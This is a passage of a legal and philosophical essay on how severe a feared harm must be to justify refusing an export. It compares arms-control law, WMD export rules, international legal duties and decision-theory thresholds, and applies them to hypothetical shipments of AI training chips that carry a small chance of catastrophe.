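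Clapham's objection has much less force against refusing the chips. In that case, the official uses severity as a reason to withhold an export, so the state does not help anyone commit a crime for the sake of a greater good. A government could accept the objection in full and still adopt a severity-adjusted threshold, but it would then have to refuse the missiles too, unless it made a special exception for people defending themselves against mass murder.

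### Accidents under Article 7

The comparison assumed that an AI catastrophe is a kind of harm that Article 7 covers. The article was written for conventional arms, as the working group's chair reminded members in 2026 after some delegations raised dual-use technologies. Even if a government copied the article's wording into a law on chips, that wording would be hard to apply to a catastrophic accident.

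The violations and offences in Article 7(1)(b) require someone to break the law, even if the exported items only facilitate them. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a pathogen, the chips that trained the model might well have facilitated the attack. But if a company obeys every law and then loses control of its model, there may be no violation for the chips to have facilitated.

The Harvard clinic's account of human rights law suggests a partial way round this. A state can violate that law by failing to take adequate steps to prevent, investigate and punish abuses by private actors, including companies. A government that let a reckless laboratory operate unsupervised might therefore breach its duty to protect life, and the exported chips would have facilitated the breach. The argument is strongest when the danger was foreseeable and the regulator did nothing. It fails if the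 regulator took every reasonable precaution and the disaster happened anyway, which could realistically happen with a technology its own makers understand poorly. The clinic was also writing about gender-based violence, which always involves a human attacker.

Article 7(1)(a), on peace and security, looks more promising because it does not require a perpetrator. Casey-Maslen and colleagues quote a dictionary definition of security as being protected from or not exposed to danger, and an accident could clearly undermine security in that sense.

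Under Article 7(1)(b), officials assess whether the arms "could" be used to commit violations, but for peace and security they must assess whether the arms "would" undermine it. Casey-Maslen and colleagues argue that the drafters chose the different words deliberately, and that "would" implies a high probability. Neither a "vague possibility" nor "even a firm conviction without evidence" is enough. The Harvard clinic also reads "would" as requiring more certainty. On this interpretation, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe falls far below the threshold.

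| Harm | What officials must assess | Does it need a violation or an offence? | Could it cover a 0.1% chance of an accidental catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations and offences, Article 7(1)(b) | Whether someone "could" use the item to commit or facilitate one | Yes | Only if a state or someone else broke the law |
| Undermining peace and security, Article 7(1)(a) | Whether the item "would" do so | No | Not if "would" means a high probability |

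Article 7(1) requires states to assess the "potential" that the arms would undermine peace and security, and Article 7(3) refers to a "risk" of that consequence. Both words suggest that something less than near-certainty might count. Casey-Maslen and colleagues concede that, for this reason, the practical difference between "would" and "could" is arguably minimal, but they conclude that it still matters.

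The other reply defines security as not being exposed to danger. On that definition, an export that exposes everyone to a 0.1% chance of death undermines security immediately and with certainty, even if the catastrophe never happens. But every shipment of weapons exposes somebody to some danger, so the argument would rule out almost the whole arms trade. To avoid this, it would need a further rule about how much danger is too much, which is the threshold it was supposed to provide.

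The commentators' reading of "would" also applies to the benefits. If an export counts as contributing to peace and security only when the contribution is highly probable, a company cannot justify its application by speculating that the export might deter a war. A late edit changed the question from whether the *export* would contribute to peace and security to whether the *arms* would. Casey-Maslen and colleagues infer from this that the specific goods must make the difference, and that a buyer's general need for weapons is not enough.

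### The British exception for F-35 parts

The UK has already continued an arms export because stopping it would have posed a large and unquantified danger to security. On 2 September 2024 the government suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. The foreign secretary, David Lammy, had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law, so there was a clear risk of serious violations. The High Court's judgment in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025) records that he described this as "the only conclusion available to him". But the government exempted parts for F-35 fighter jets from the suspension, unless officials could identify them as going to Israel.

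Eight partner countries build and maintain the F-35. The UK is the second-largest supplier of components after the United States and the only source of many of them. British parts go to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and into a global pool of spares. Israel buys the aircraft and can draw on the pool, although it is not a partner.

The defence secretary advised that the UK could not cut off Israel without affecting the whole F-35 programme. He wrote that even a brief suspension for all F-35 countries would have a "profound impact on international peace and security", that it would weaken American confidence in the UK and NATO, and that adversaries would take advantage.

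Officials told the trade secretary that he could either apply the licensing criteria to F-35 parts, including the duty to refuse when there is a clear risk, or depart from them, and he chose to depart from them. The 2021 statement that introduced the criteria allows "specific measures" in specific cases if ministers announce them to Parliament. Ministers found a clear risk in Gaza and set aside the rule that would have required them to refuse. They did not claim that the importance of the F-35 made the risk any less clear.

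Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organization, argued the exception broke the Arms Trade Treaty. It read Article 7 as prohibiting any transfer that would more likely than not lead to a serious violation. The government answered that Article 7 calls for a balance. It said the danger from a suspension was immediate, while the misuse of British parts was uncertain, and that Israel did not depend on F-35s to continue the war.

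The judges declined to choose between these readings because English courts generally have no power to interpret a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law. They found no exception that applied. The case shows how the UK government understands "overriding risk", but it is not judicial authority for that understanding.

Al-Haq argued that ministers had "calibrated" the damage from suspending the licences but had not similarly assessed the severity of the harm to people in Gaza. The High Court accepted the factual part of this argument. Even the secret evidence contained no assessment of how likely or how grave the violations would be, beyond the findings that Israel was not committed to the law and that the risk was clear. The judges still held that the process was rational, because the trade secretary believed that the risks of suspension "dramatically outweighed" the risks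 of supply and could reasonably think that further calibration would not change the result.

In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025). Lord Justice Dingemans wrote that ministers could take the view that the need to keep supplying the parts "would always outweigh" the risks on the other side. Lady Justice Andrews had been more cautious that August, when she rejected the same point on paper. She noted that the government had not claimed that nothing could ever outweigh the risks of suspension, but said that the answer is sometimes obvious without detailed estimates.

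Her version is easier to defend. A buyer doesn't need an exact valuation to know that a house costs more than a bicycle. But ministers can only make such a comparison if they have a rough upper limit for the harm on each side, and nobody had estimated how grave the violations in Gaza might be. The version that Dingemans accepted goes further. It holds that one side outweighs the other whatever the other contains, which gives officials no reason to examine the other side.

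The episode still supports the case for governments taking catastrophic risks seriously. Ministers acted on a severe harm they could not quantify, relying on expert judgment, some of it secret, about what would happen if a major partner stopped supplying the programme. If evidence of that quality can justify an export despite a clear risk, it can presumably justify some refusals too. The courts would probably also defer to ministers on a refusal, since the Court of Appeal left the weighing of national security to the executive.

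The defence secretary presented the harm from a suspension as immediate and almost certain, so the Al-Haq case does not support acting on a 0.1% chance. The judges also decided only that Al-Haq had no arguable claim, and courts do not normally treat such rulings as authority in later cases.

A government could also use the same reasoning to justify approving a dangerous shipment of chips. It could say that the country would lose its technological lead or an ally's trust if it refused, describe that loss as a profound threat to security, and never estimate the probability or scale of the catastrophe the shipment might cause.

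## Legal rules that demand less probability when the harm is graver

Neither the "clear risk" standard nor the "overriding risk" standard includes a written rule that a worse harm can be less probable and still meet the standard. Lawmakers and judges in some other fields have come closer to such a rule. Of these fields, the closest to arms licensing is the control of weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons) and the missiles that carry them.

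### Goods on no list

Suppose a trading company orders a corrosion-resistant pump that falls just short of the specification on the control list. The pump would suit either a fertilizer plant or a factory making nerve gas. A catch-all control lets officials examine the sale anyway. The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) required a licence for unlisted goods if the authorities had told the exporter that they "are or may be intended" for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The European Union (2021) kept this test in Article 4 of its present Dual-Use Regulation, which replaced the 2009 law.

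"May be intended" is a low standard, since officials need only a possibility that someone has a forbidden purpose. When it is met, the exporter has to apply for a licence, which officials can still grant. An exporter acting on its own information must notify the authorities only if it is aware that the goods are intended for such weapons, although member states can also require a licence from exporters who have grounds for suspicion.

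Article 4 covers more destinations when the potential harm is graver. It applies to every destination for weapons of mass destruction, but mainly to countries under an arms embargo for ordinary military uses.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in its rule *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, forbids companies to send any item to most countries without a licence if they know that it will be used, even indirectly, in certain nuclear activities. The bureau explained in 2004 that knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignored what it knew or avoided finding out more.

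This definition has become more important in enforcement. In July 2025 an exporter of chip-design software agreed to a $140 million resolution over sales to China. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), on NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, reports that the bureau's part of the settlement depended on what the company had "reason to know" as well as what it actually knew.

The definition of "knowledge" in the American export regulations, which includes awareness of a "high probability", is a poor example of a threshold that falls as the harm gets worse. High probability is a demanding test, and a company that sees a 10% chance of nuclear use probably does not "know" of one. The definition also applies to almost all of the regulations, whatever the feared harm. US law has used the same standard for foreign bribery since 1988, as NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog points out.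 In both areas, its purpose is to catch people who deliberately avoid learning the facts.

The test for refusing a licence can differ from the test for requiring one. In 2006 the U.S. Department of Commerce said its policy was to deny an application to export unlisted goods for a missile-related use if officials found that the export would make "a material contribution" to the spread of missiles. That test concerns causal contribution, and officials apply it after the catch-all has made a licence necessary.

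### An unacceptable risk of diversion

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear export controls, has a rule that is closer to a severity-adjusted threshold. Its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* cover goods that have ordinary uses, such as industrial equipment and measuring instruments, but "can make a major contribution" to a nuclear explosive programme. Under the guidelines, suppliers should not authorize a transfer for use in a nuclear explosive activity in a country without nuclear weapons or, in general, when there is "an unacceptable risk of diversion to such an ...".

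The word "unacceptable" lets officials consider how severe a harm would be in a way that "clear" does not. A licensing office may accept a 2% chance that a criminal gets hold of a shipment of hunting rifles, but probably not a 2% chance that a secret weapons programme gets hold of uranium-enrichment equipment. Both risks are equally clear, so an official who finds only the second one unacceptable must be responding to the severity of the harm.

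But the word gives officials very little guidance. The guidelines contain no figure, and two governments could agree on the probability of diversion and the damage a bomb would do, yet disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. The guidelines are also a political commitment, which each member carries out through its own laws. Still, they call for refusal when the risk is unacceptable, even if diversion is unlikely.

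### Refusing by type

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement among 35 governments, applies stricter rules to the most dangerous items it covers, known as Category I. These include complete rockets and drones that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres. The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* call for particular restraint in exporting these items "regardless of their purpose", with "a strong presumption to deny". Members may approve a sale only on rare occasions, and only if the buyer's government first gives binding undertakings and the exporting government takes responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose. Members will not authorize any transfer of factories that make Category I items "until further notice".

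An official reviewing an application to export a Category I rocket does not have to estimate the chance that the buyer will put a nuclear warhead on it, because the drafters made a general judgment about such rockets when they wrote the list. Even if only one in 200 would-be buyers had nuclear ambitions, the presumption of denial would still apply to the other 199.

Under the same guidelines, a strong presumption of denial applies to less capable missiles only if the government judges, from "all available, persuasive information", that the buyer intends to use them to deliver weapons of mass destruction. That requires fairly good evidence about a particular buyer, whereas officials start from refusal for a Category I item even if they know nothing bad about the buyer.

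The two approaches work differently, though people sometimes describe both as lowering the threshold for grave harms. Officials applying the EU's catch-all look at a particular sale and can act on weak evidence, while those applying a presumption by type need hardly any evidence about the sale. The presumption is quicker and more predictable, and it gives a government that wants an order less room to persuade itself that the risk is small. It is also indiscriminate. The MTCR's members say they don't want to impede national space programmes, but a rocket that can launch a satellite can usually carry a warhead too.

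A control list based on performance also becomes outdated. The regime dates from 1987, when few governments were buying large drones. In July 2020 the United States began treating some Category I drones, those with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour, as if they were in the less sensitive Category II. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that one aim was to sell more of them. Speaking for the State Department in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020) presented the change as a responsible way to implement the presumption. American controls on AI chips also use performance limits, and chip performance changes much faster.

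### Genocide and "serious risk"

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the enclave of Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys. Bosnia had already sued Yugoslavia, whose legal successor is Serbia, under the 1948 Genocide Convention. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice considered separately whether Serbia had been complicit in the genocide and whether it had failed to prevent it.

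A state is complicit in genocide only if it helped the killers "with full knowledge of the facts". The judges did not find Belgrade complicit because they were not satisfied that anyone had told it of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. The duty to prevent genocide arises earlier, when a state learns, or "should normally have learned", of "a serious risk that genocide will be committed". The judges did not say how probable genocide must be for the risk to count as serious. Since every genocide is grave, "serious" presumably refers to the likelihood of genocide rather than its gravity.

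Applying that test, the judges held Belgrade responsible by twelve votes to three. Belgrade had close political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serbs, and its leaders knew how deeply the two communities in the region hated each other. On 14 July the EU's negotiator, Carl Bildt, pressed President Slobodan Milošević to let aid workers reach the people of the enclave. The judges found that Belgrade did nothing to prevent the massacres.

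A state under this duty must use "all means reasonably available" to it, and a state with more influence over the likely killers must do more. The court didn't set a separate rule for arms suppliers. But stopping the shipments is an obvious means of prevention for a government that is arming the likely killers, so a serious risk could oblige it to refuse to supply them.

In the judgment, complicity required full knowledge but failure to prevent required only a serious risk, because the judges distinguished between helping to commit a crime and failing to stop it. Both claims concerned the same massacre, so a difference in severity cannot explain the lower threshold. The judges also declined to set a general rule for other treaties that require states to prevent something.

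A state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide happens, so a state that ignores a serious risk escapes responsibility if none occurs. Under the EU rule, by contrast, an official who licenses weapons despite a clear risk has broken the rule even if the buyer never fires them. The genocide rule is workable when a court can hear the case afterwards, but it would be much less useful for a harm that might leave no court or claimant.

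The judges held that Belgrade could not escape responsibility by showing that its best efforts would have failed. One reason was that several states acting together might succeed where one could not. The court considered the chance of success only when deciding damages. It awarded none, because nobody could show with enough certainty that action by Belgrade would have averted the massacre.

### A low probability of disaster

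The International Law Commission is a UN body of lawyers who draft rules for states. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) apply to lawful activities, such as running nuclear plants or chemical works, that carry a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm", meaning harm in another country. Article 2 directly accounts for severity by defining that risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm".

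According to the commentary, the threshold depends on the combined effect of how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do. The commission describes a spectrum between the two cases in the definition. It excludes a very low probability of merely significant harm, because it did not want to burden "virtually any activity". It doesn't say whether the definition covers a very low probability of disaster.

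The commission did not give a formula for combining the two quantities either. The simplest would be to multiply them. Suppose that a 50% chance of killing ten people across the border, or five expected deaths, is just enough to count as significant. An accident that would kill 100,000 people would then count at a probability of one in 20,000, and one that would kill all eight billion would count at one in 1.6 billion. A threshold that low would include the kind of far-fetched danger that the commission presumably wanted to leave out. The threshold therefore doesn't have to fall in exact proportion to the harm, and the articles leave states to decide how steeply it should fall.

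The state must then take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm or at least minimize the risk. It must assess the danger, require that the activity get its authorization beforehand, and monitor the activity. The commission calls this a duty of due diligence, meaning that a state must make a proper effort but need not guarantee success. It wrote that the degree of care should be proportional to the hazard. Neighbouring countries have a right to take part in managing the risk, but they cannot veto the activity. The articles do not forbid an activity solely because it carries a small chance of disaster.

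The commission was stricter about existing permissions than the Dutch Supreme Court was in the F-35 case. Under Article 6 of its draft, states must review authorizations they have already given for activities that the articles cover. The commentary mentions a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and structures later found to have a hidden weakness. A government that followed this approach would have to review an old licence when a new danger emerged.

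The commission supports its view of due diligence by citing a dispute about supplying a weapon. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which became a Confederate warship and attacked Union merchant vessels. In the later arbitration, the United States argued that Britain had owed "a diligence proportioned to the magnitude of the subject". Britain argued for the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The commission reads the award as favouring the American view, so the idea that a supplier should take more care when more is at stake is at least 150 years old.

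Three features of the 2001 articles limit their use for AI chips. First, the main duties fall on the state where the hazardous activity takes place. If a company trains a model abroad, the country with the data centre has to assess and authorize the training. The articles encourage other states to cooperate but do not require them to. A chip-exporting country could fairly argue that the articles do not cover its licensing decision.

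The harm must also follow from the "physical consequences" of an activity. In the commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger that the explosives blow up by accident, but not that someone uses them in a war. The Arms Trade Treaty is almost the reverse, since it deals well with misuse and badly with accidents. An AI model that escapes its developers' control looks more like the exploding stockpile, but a lawyer could argue that the harm came from the software's behaviour rather than from any physical quality of the computers.

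Finally, the articles are still a draft. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a UN record last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. Courts can still use the articles as evidence of what the law requires.

### The climate opinion

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which is not binding but carries a lot of weight, the International Court of Justice held that states have a general duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. Whether an activity poses a risk of such harm depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm, so a graver harm can count as a risk at a lower probability. As either rises, the standard of conduct that a state must meet becomes "more demanding".

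The judges rejected some states' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to its neighbour and that climate change is too diffuse. They held that the combined effect of many acts can make a risk significant, even if each act is insignificant on its own and nobody can work out a particular state's share. That reasoning could help the case for restricting chip exports, since an exporter can nearly always say that one shipment adds little to the overall danger.

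The opinion is less helpful when the danger itself is in dispute. The judges imposed a stringent standard partly because the risk to the climate was "indisputably established". They relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which they treated as the best available science, and could point to measured warming, rising seas and damaged ecosystems. No comparable body of observations exists for a civilization-scale harm from AI.

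For weaker evidence, the judges adopted a test from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. A state fails to act with due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The judges connected this test with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay. A plausible indication is a much lower bar than a clear risk, but a state can meet the resulting duty by commissioning research, imposing safeguards, or refusing permission. The judges also said that states must, as far as they can, "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess a danger, so a government can't rely on its own ignorance if it had the means to find out.

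### Asylum seekers and companies

Unlike these rules, asylum law provides a number. In 1987 the US Supreme Court interpreted two protections for people who feared persecution in their home countries. One prevents the government from deporting someone to a country where persecution is "more likely than not". The other is asylum, which is open to refugees with a "well-founded fear" of persecution. The government argued that the two tests were the same.

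In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca*, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the "well-founded fear" standard for asylum differs from the "more likely than not" standard for withholding of deportation, and that a fear can be well founded when the chance of persecution is far below 50%. The court borrowed an example from a textbook on refugee law, in which the authorities of an imaginary country kill every tenth man or send him to a labour camp. Anyone who escaped would obviously have a well-founded fear of going back. The court used 10% as an example of a sufficient chance, not as a minimum.

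The feared harm is persecution under both tests, so severity can't be the reason one is easier to meet, and the gap between them doesn't prove that the law accepts lower probabilities for terrible harms. The important difference is in what a person gains by meeting each test. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that someone who meets the stricter test is entitled not to be sent to the dangerous country, while someone who meets the easier one can only ask the attorney general for asylum, which is discretionary. A 10% chance is also 100 times the 0.1% in the example of the AI company's chip order.

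The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, concern companies and are not legally binding. Under Principle 24, a business that cannot deal with every possible harm to human rights at once should begin with the harms that are most severe, or that would become impossible to remedy if it waited. Severity depends on the gravity of the harm, the number of people affected and how far the harm could be put right afterwards.

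Human extinction would rank first on all three measures. A chipmaker that could investigate only 50 of its 1,000 customers would have good reason to start with those who train the most capable models, even if misuse by other customers were more likely. This ranking helps the company decide whom to investigate first, but not how probable a catastrophe must be before it should turn down an order. Under the principles, a company should consider ending a business relationship if it lacks the influence to prevent harm, and should allow less time for improvement when an abuse is more severe, but the final decision is left to its own judgment.

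### Care, prevention and refusal

The table puts these triggers beside the duties that follow from them.

| Rule | Trigger | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU catch-all | Goods "may be intended" for weapons of mass destruction | The exporter applies for a licence |
| Nuclear suppliers' guidelines | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion | In general, refusal |
| Missile guidelines, Category I | The type of item | Refusal, with rare exceptions |
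| Duty to prevent genocide | "Serious risk" | All means reasonably available |
| 2001 articles | Includes a low probability of disaster | Assessment, authorization and care |
| Climate opinion | "Plausible indications" of risk | The state must not disregard the risk |
| US protection from deportation | "More likely than not" | The government may not deport the person to that country |
| US asylum | "Well-founded fear", for which 10% can be enough | The government may grant asylum |
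| UN Guiding Principles | The most severe harms come first | The company deals with them first |

Many of the lower thresholds trigger weaker duties. Opening a file is much less burdensome than blocking a sale, so an official can reasonably do it on weaker evidence. So someone who wants to refuse a chip export because of a 0.1% danger cannot rely on "may be intended" or "plausible indications" alone. Those phrases support a duty to investigate, and perhaps to require a licence, but they don't establish a duty to refuse at the same probability.

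The nuclear and missile guidelines are better precedents for refusing exports. Governments wrote them for some of the worst weapons they knew of, and neither set requires officials to show that a particular buyer will probably misuse the goods. A similar rule for chips could forbid exports that carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, or create a presumption that the largest orders will be refused.

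Nobody doubts that a nuclear weapon works, so an official assessing a sensitive machine tool wonders only what the buyer will do with it. With a frontier training run, experts also disagree about whether the process can produce a catastrophe at all.

Two hypothetical cases show how orders with the same individual risk can carry different combined risks. In the nuclear case, each of 1,000 buyers has an independent 0.1% chance of diverting equipment to a bomb programme. If officials approve every sale, the chance of at least one diversion is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the AI case, there is a 10% chance that frontier training can cause a catastrophe. If it can, each of 1,000 orders has an independent 1% chance of causing one. Each order again carries a 0.1% risk, but the chance of catastrophe from approving them all is only about 10%. Refusing all 1,000 orders prevents nothing if frontier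 training can't cause a catastrophe, but if it can, approving them all makes one almost certain.

Nuclear suppliers can also learn from a diversion they discover and tighten their controls before the buyer finishes a bomb. AI regulators may get useful warnings from smaller failures, but they can't count on them. The 2001 articles and the climate opinion come closest to addressing doubt about whether a danger exists. The commission asked what "a properly informed observer" would have recognized as a risk, and the court required states to look for the evidence. Neither explained what a state should do if properly informed observers still disagree after it has looked carefully.

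## Setting a threshold from the costs of two mistakes

The International Law Commission accepted that a disaster should count as a risk at a lower probability than a lesser harm, but it left states to decide how much lower. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives a way to calculate this from how bad each wrong decision would be.

A licensing official can make two mistakes. The first, with cost S, is to approve an export that leads to serious harm. The second, with cost R, is to refuse an export that would have done no harm, which deprives the seller, the buyer and others of its benefits. A stricter rule produces fewer harmful exports but more needless refusals, and no rule avoids both mistakes, because the official has to decide before knowing what the buyer will do.

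Let p be the probability that harm follows if the official grants the licence, and assume for now that a refusal would prevent it.

| | Harm would follow (probability p) | No harm would follow (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant the licence | S | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | R |

The expected cost of granting the licence is p × S, and the expected cost of refusing is (1 − p) × R. Refusing is therefore better when

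pS > (1 − p)R.

Adding pR to both sides gives p(R + S) > R, and dividing by R + S gives p > R/(R + S). The threshold is

p* = R/(R + S).

If the two mistakes cost the same, p* is 50%. If S is nine times R, it is 10%. If S is a million times R, it is 1 in 1,000,001, or about one in a million. (Whether anyone should act on a probability that small is a separate dispute.)

Doctors have a version of this formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If refusing the export is the treatment, B becomes S, H becomes R, and the two formulas are the same. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome in both the probability and the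 cost. An official would do this by putting the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and then also reducing S because a catastrophe is so unlikely.

The medical model goes back to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives two thresholds for cases where a test is available. If the probability of disease falls between them, the doctor should test before deciding whether to treat. A licensing office can likewise ask for more information before it decides. The distance between the thresholds depends on how reliable the test is. A safety test that can't tell a dangerous AI model from a harmless one is a poor reason to postpone a decision.

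### What "more likely than not" implies

Judges have reasoned about standards of proof in a similar way. The U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a New York judge's finding that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge thought this more likely than not, but conceded that the evidence might not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court held that the Constitution required the stricter standard.

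Justice Harlan, agreeing, explained why the standards differ. In a lawsuit over money, a mistake in favour of one side is generally no worse than a mistake in favour of the other, so the court can ask which account is more probable. Convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, so criminal courts require stronger proof. If a wrongful conviction were ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula would put the threshold for conviction at 10/11, or about 91%.

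An official who refuses exports only when harm is more likely than not treats a harmful export and a needless refusal as equally bad. That could be reasonable for a shipment of hunting rifles. For the AI company's chip order, it means giving a lost sale the same weight as the death of everyone on Earth. A government that doesn't consider the two mistakes equally bad might still prefer a 50% rule because it is easy to explain and hard to abuse.

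Criminal law sets a high threshold for conviction because convicting an innocent person is a graver mistake than acquitting a guilty one. The threshold for refusing an arms export should be lower, since the graver mistake there is usually to let the sale proceed. The philosopher Larry Laudan has proposed lowering the threshold in criminal trials too, for serial felons, because wrongly acquitting them is likely to do more harm. He would convict them on "clear and convincing evidence", which he equates with a probability of guilt of roughly 70%.

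Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, accepts the logic but dislikes its consequences. Jurors who were already 80% sure of guilt because of the defendant's record could convict even if the other evidence pointed towards innocence. Police would also have more reason to blame unsolved crimes on people with records.

Exporters could face the same problem. Suppose officials start with a 0.1% estimate of danger for every large chip order, and the threshold is one in a million. To get a licence, a company would need evidence about 1,000 times more likely to appear if its order were safe than if it were dangerous. It is hard to imagine a test that good for a model nobody has trained yet, so with a threshold this low, the outcome would depend almost entirely on the officials' starting estimate.

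### Judge Hand's barge

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard the barge to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals, Second Circuit, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless.

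Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if B < PL. Dividing by L gives a probability threshold of B/L, above which the owner must take the precaution.

That gives the same answer as R/(R + S). If an accident was coming, the attendant would save L but still cost B, so the mistake of not hiring one costs L − B, which is S. If no accident was coming, the mistake of hiring one costs B, which is R. The formula then gives B/(B + L − B), or B/L. With a $100 attendant and a $1,000 injury, the threshold is 10%, and S is $900, nine times R.

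Hand held only that the company should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. He was also ruling on a precaution, which is usually less burdensome than giving up the activity, and the same is true of exports. If a mitigating measure is much less of a burden than a refusal and removes most of the danger, an official should require it at a much lower probability of harm than would justify a refusal.

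### From two costs to a falling threshold

The argument for a severity-adjusted threshold has three premises:

1. Officials can compare the costs of the two mistakes on a single scale.
2. They should choose the option with the lower expected cost, whoever bears it.
3. As the possible harm gets worse, S rises faster than R.

If all three premises are true, R becomes a smaller share of R + S as the harm gets worse, so the threshold falls. But each is open to a serious objection.

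### Lives and money on one scale

A refusal may lead to lost profits, jobs and some medical research, while a mistaken licence may lead to deaths or to humanity losing control over its own future. It isn't obvious that these harms can be compared on a single scale. For example, it is unclear whether any number of lost sales would be as bad as everyone on Earth permanently losing the power to govern themselves.

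The formula needs only the ratio of the two costs, though, and a rough lower limit on that ratio is often enough. A 0.1% risk justifies refusal if S is more than 999 times R. Someone who can't put a value on eight billion lives can still be confident that losing them is over 999 times worse than losing one order. Middling harms are harder to judge. If an official can only place S between 50 and 5,000 times R, the threshold lies between about 2% and 0.02%, and a 0.1% risk could be above or below it.

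Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, even if the person who holds it has never compared them. A person who holds that no profit can justify any chance of a death has a threshold of zero, which would stop almost all trade. An official who adopts a 5% threshold is acting as if S were 19 times R.

S also doesn't have to be proportional to the number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty do. The first has twice as many expected deaths, but choosing it to avoid the larger disaster seems reasonable. A state that shares this preference can give large disasters extra weight in S, which lowers the threshold further. How much extra weight is a moral judgment on which governments will disagree.

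### People who bear the risk and gain nothing

The formula adds together everyone's gains and losses, which can be unfair. Giving one person a 90% chance of death produces fewer expected deaths than giving a hundred people a 1% chance each, but few people would think it right to put nearly all the danger on one person. With the chips, billions of people who might gain little from the new model would share the danger without having been asked.

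Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who thought that individual rights strictly limit what others may do, asked how small a chance of harm can violate a person's rights. If any chance can, nobody may drive a car. But a minimum chance is hard to justify, since stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. According to Stockholm University, Nozick considered banning all risky actions, or allowing them and compensating the victims, and neither solution is entirely satisfactory. Compensation would not work if the harm left nobody to pay or receive it.

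The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that rights theorists would need a threshold between the risks that infringe rights and those that don't. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives a reason to doubt that a number alone can set that threshold. If a man picks one of 100,000 revolvers at random, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers, and fires it at a sleeping neighbour for fun, the chance of death is one in 600,000. A limit of one in 500,000 would permit this, but no amount of enjoyment could justify it. Yet nobody objects to making toast, which also carries a tiny chance of a fatal fire next door.

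Thomson suggested that intentions might explain the difference, because the gunman means to put the neighbour in danger. Smith replies with a case in which someone offers a man with a broken toaster a slice of toast if he will play the revolver game. The man only wants the toast, but accepting would be nearly as bad as playing for fun. By the same reasoning, a chipmaker can't excuse a serious risk to other people by saying it only wanted the money.

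These cases make it hard to defend a threshold that depends only on probability and severity, but they don't show that a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable. On the illustrative figures, the chip order gives every person alive a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. The bombs are expected to kill 120 people in a country of 30 million, an average risk of 1 in 250,000, though people near the fighting would face far more. The average risk from the chips is therefore 250 times as high, and a rights theorist can object to the chip order without adding up lives.

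But each person's risk doesn't depend on how many others share it. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the formula would give 8,000 expected deaths, but each person would face only a one-in-a-million risk, which many people would accept for a modest benefit. Someone who looks only at individual risks therefore has no reason to set a lower threshold for a catastrophe that would kill billions than for one that would kill thousands.

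T. M. Scanlon, the American philosopher who developed the best-known version of contractualism, held that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. On this view, we compare people's objections one by one and do not add them together. Contractualists have argued at length about whether a person's objection to a risk depends on their prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view) or on what eventually happens to them (the *ex post* view).

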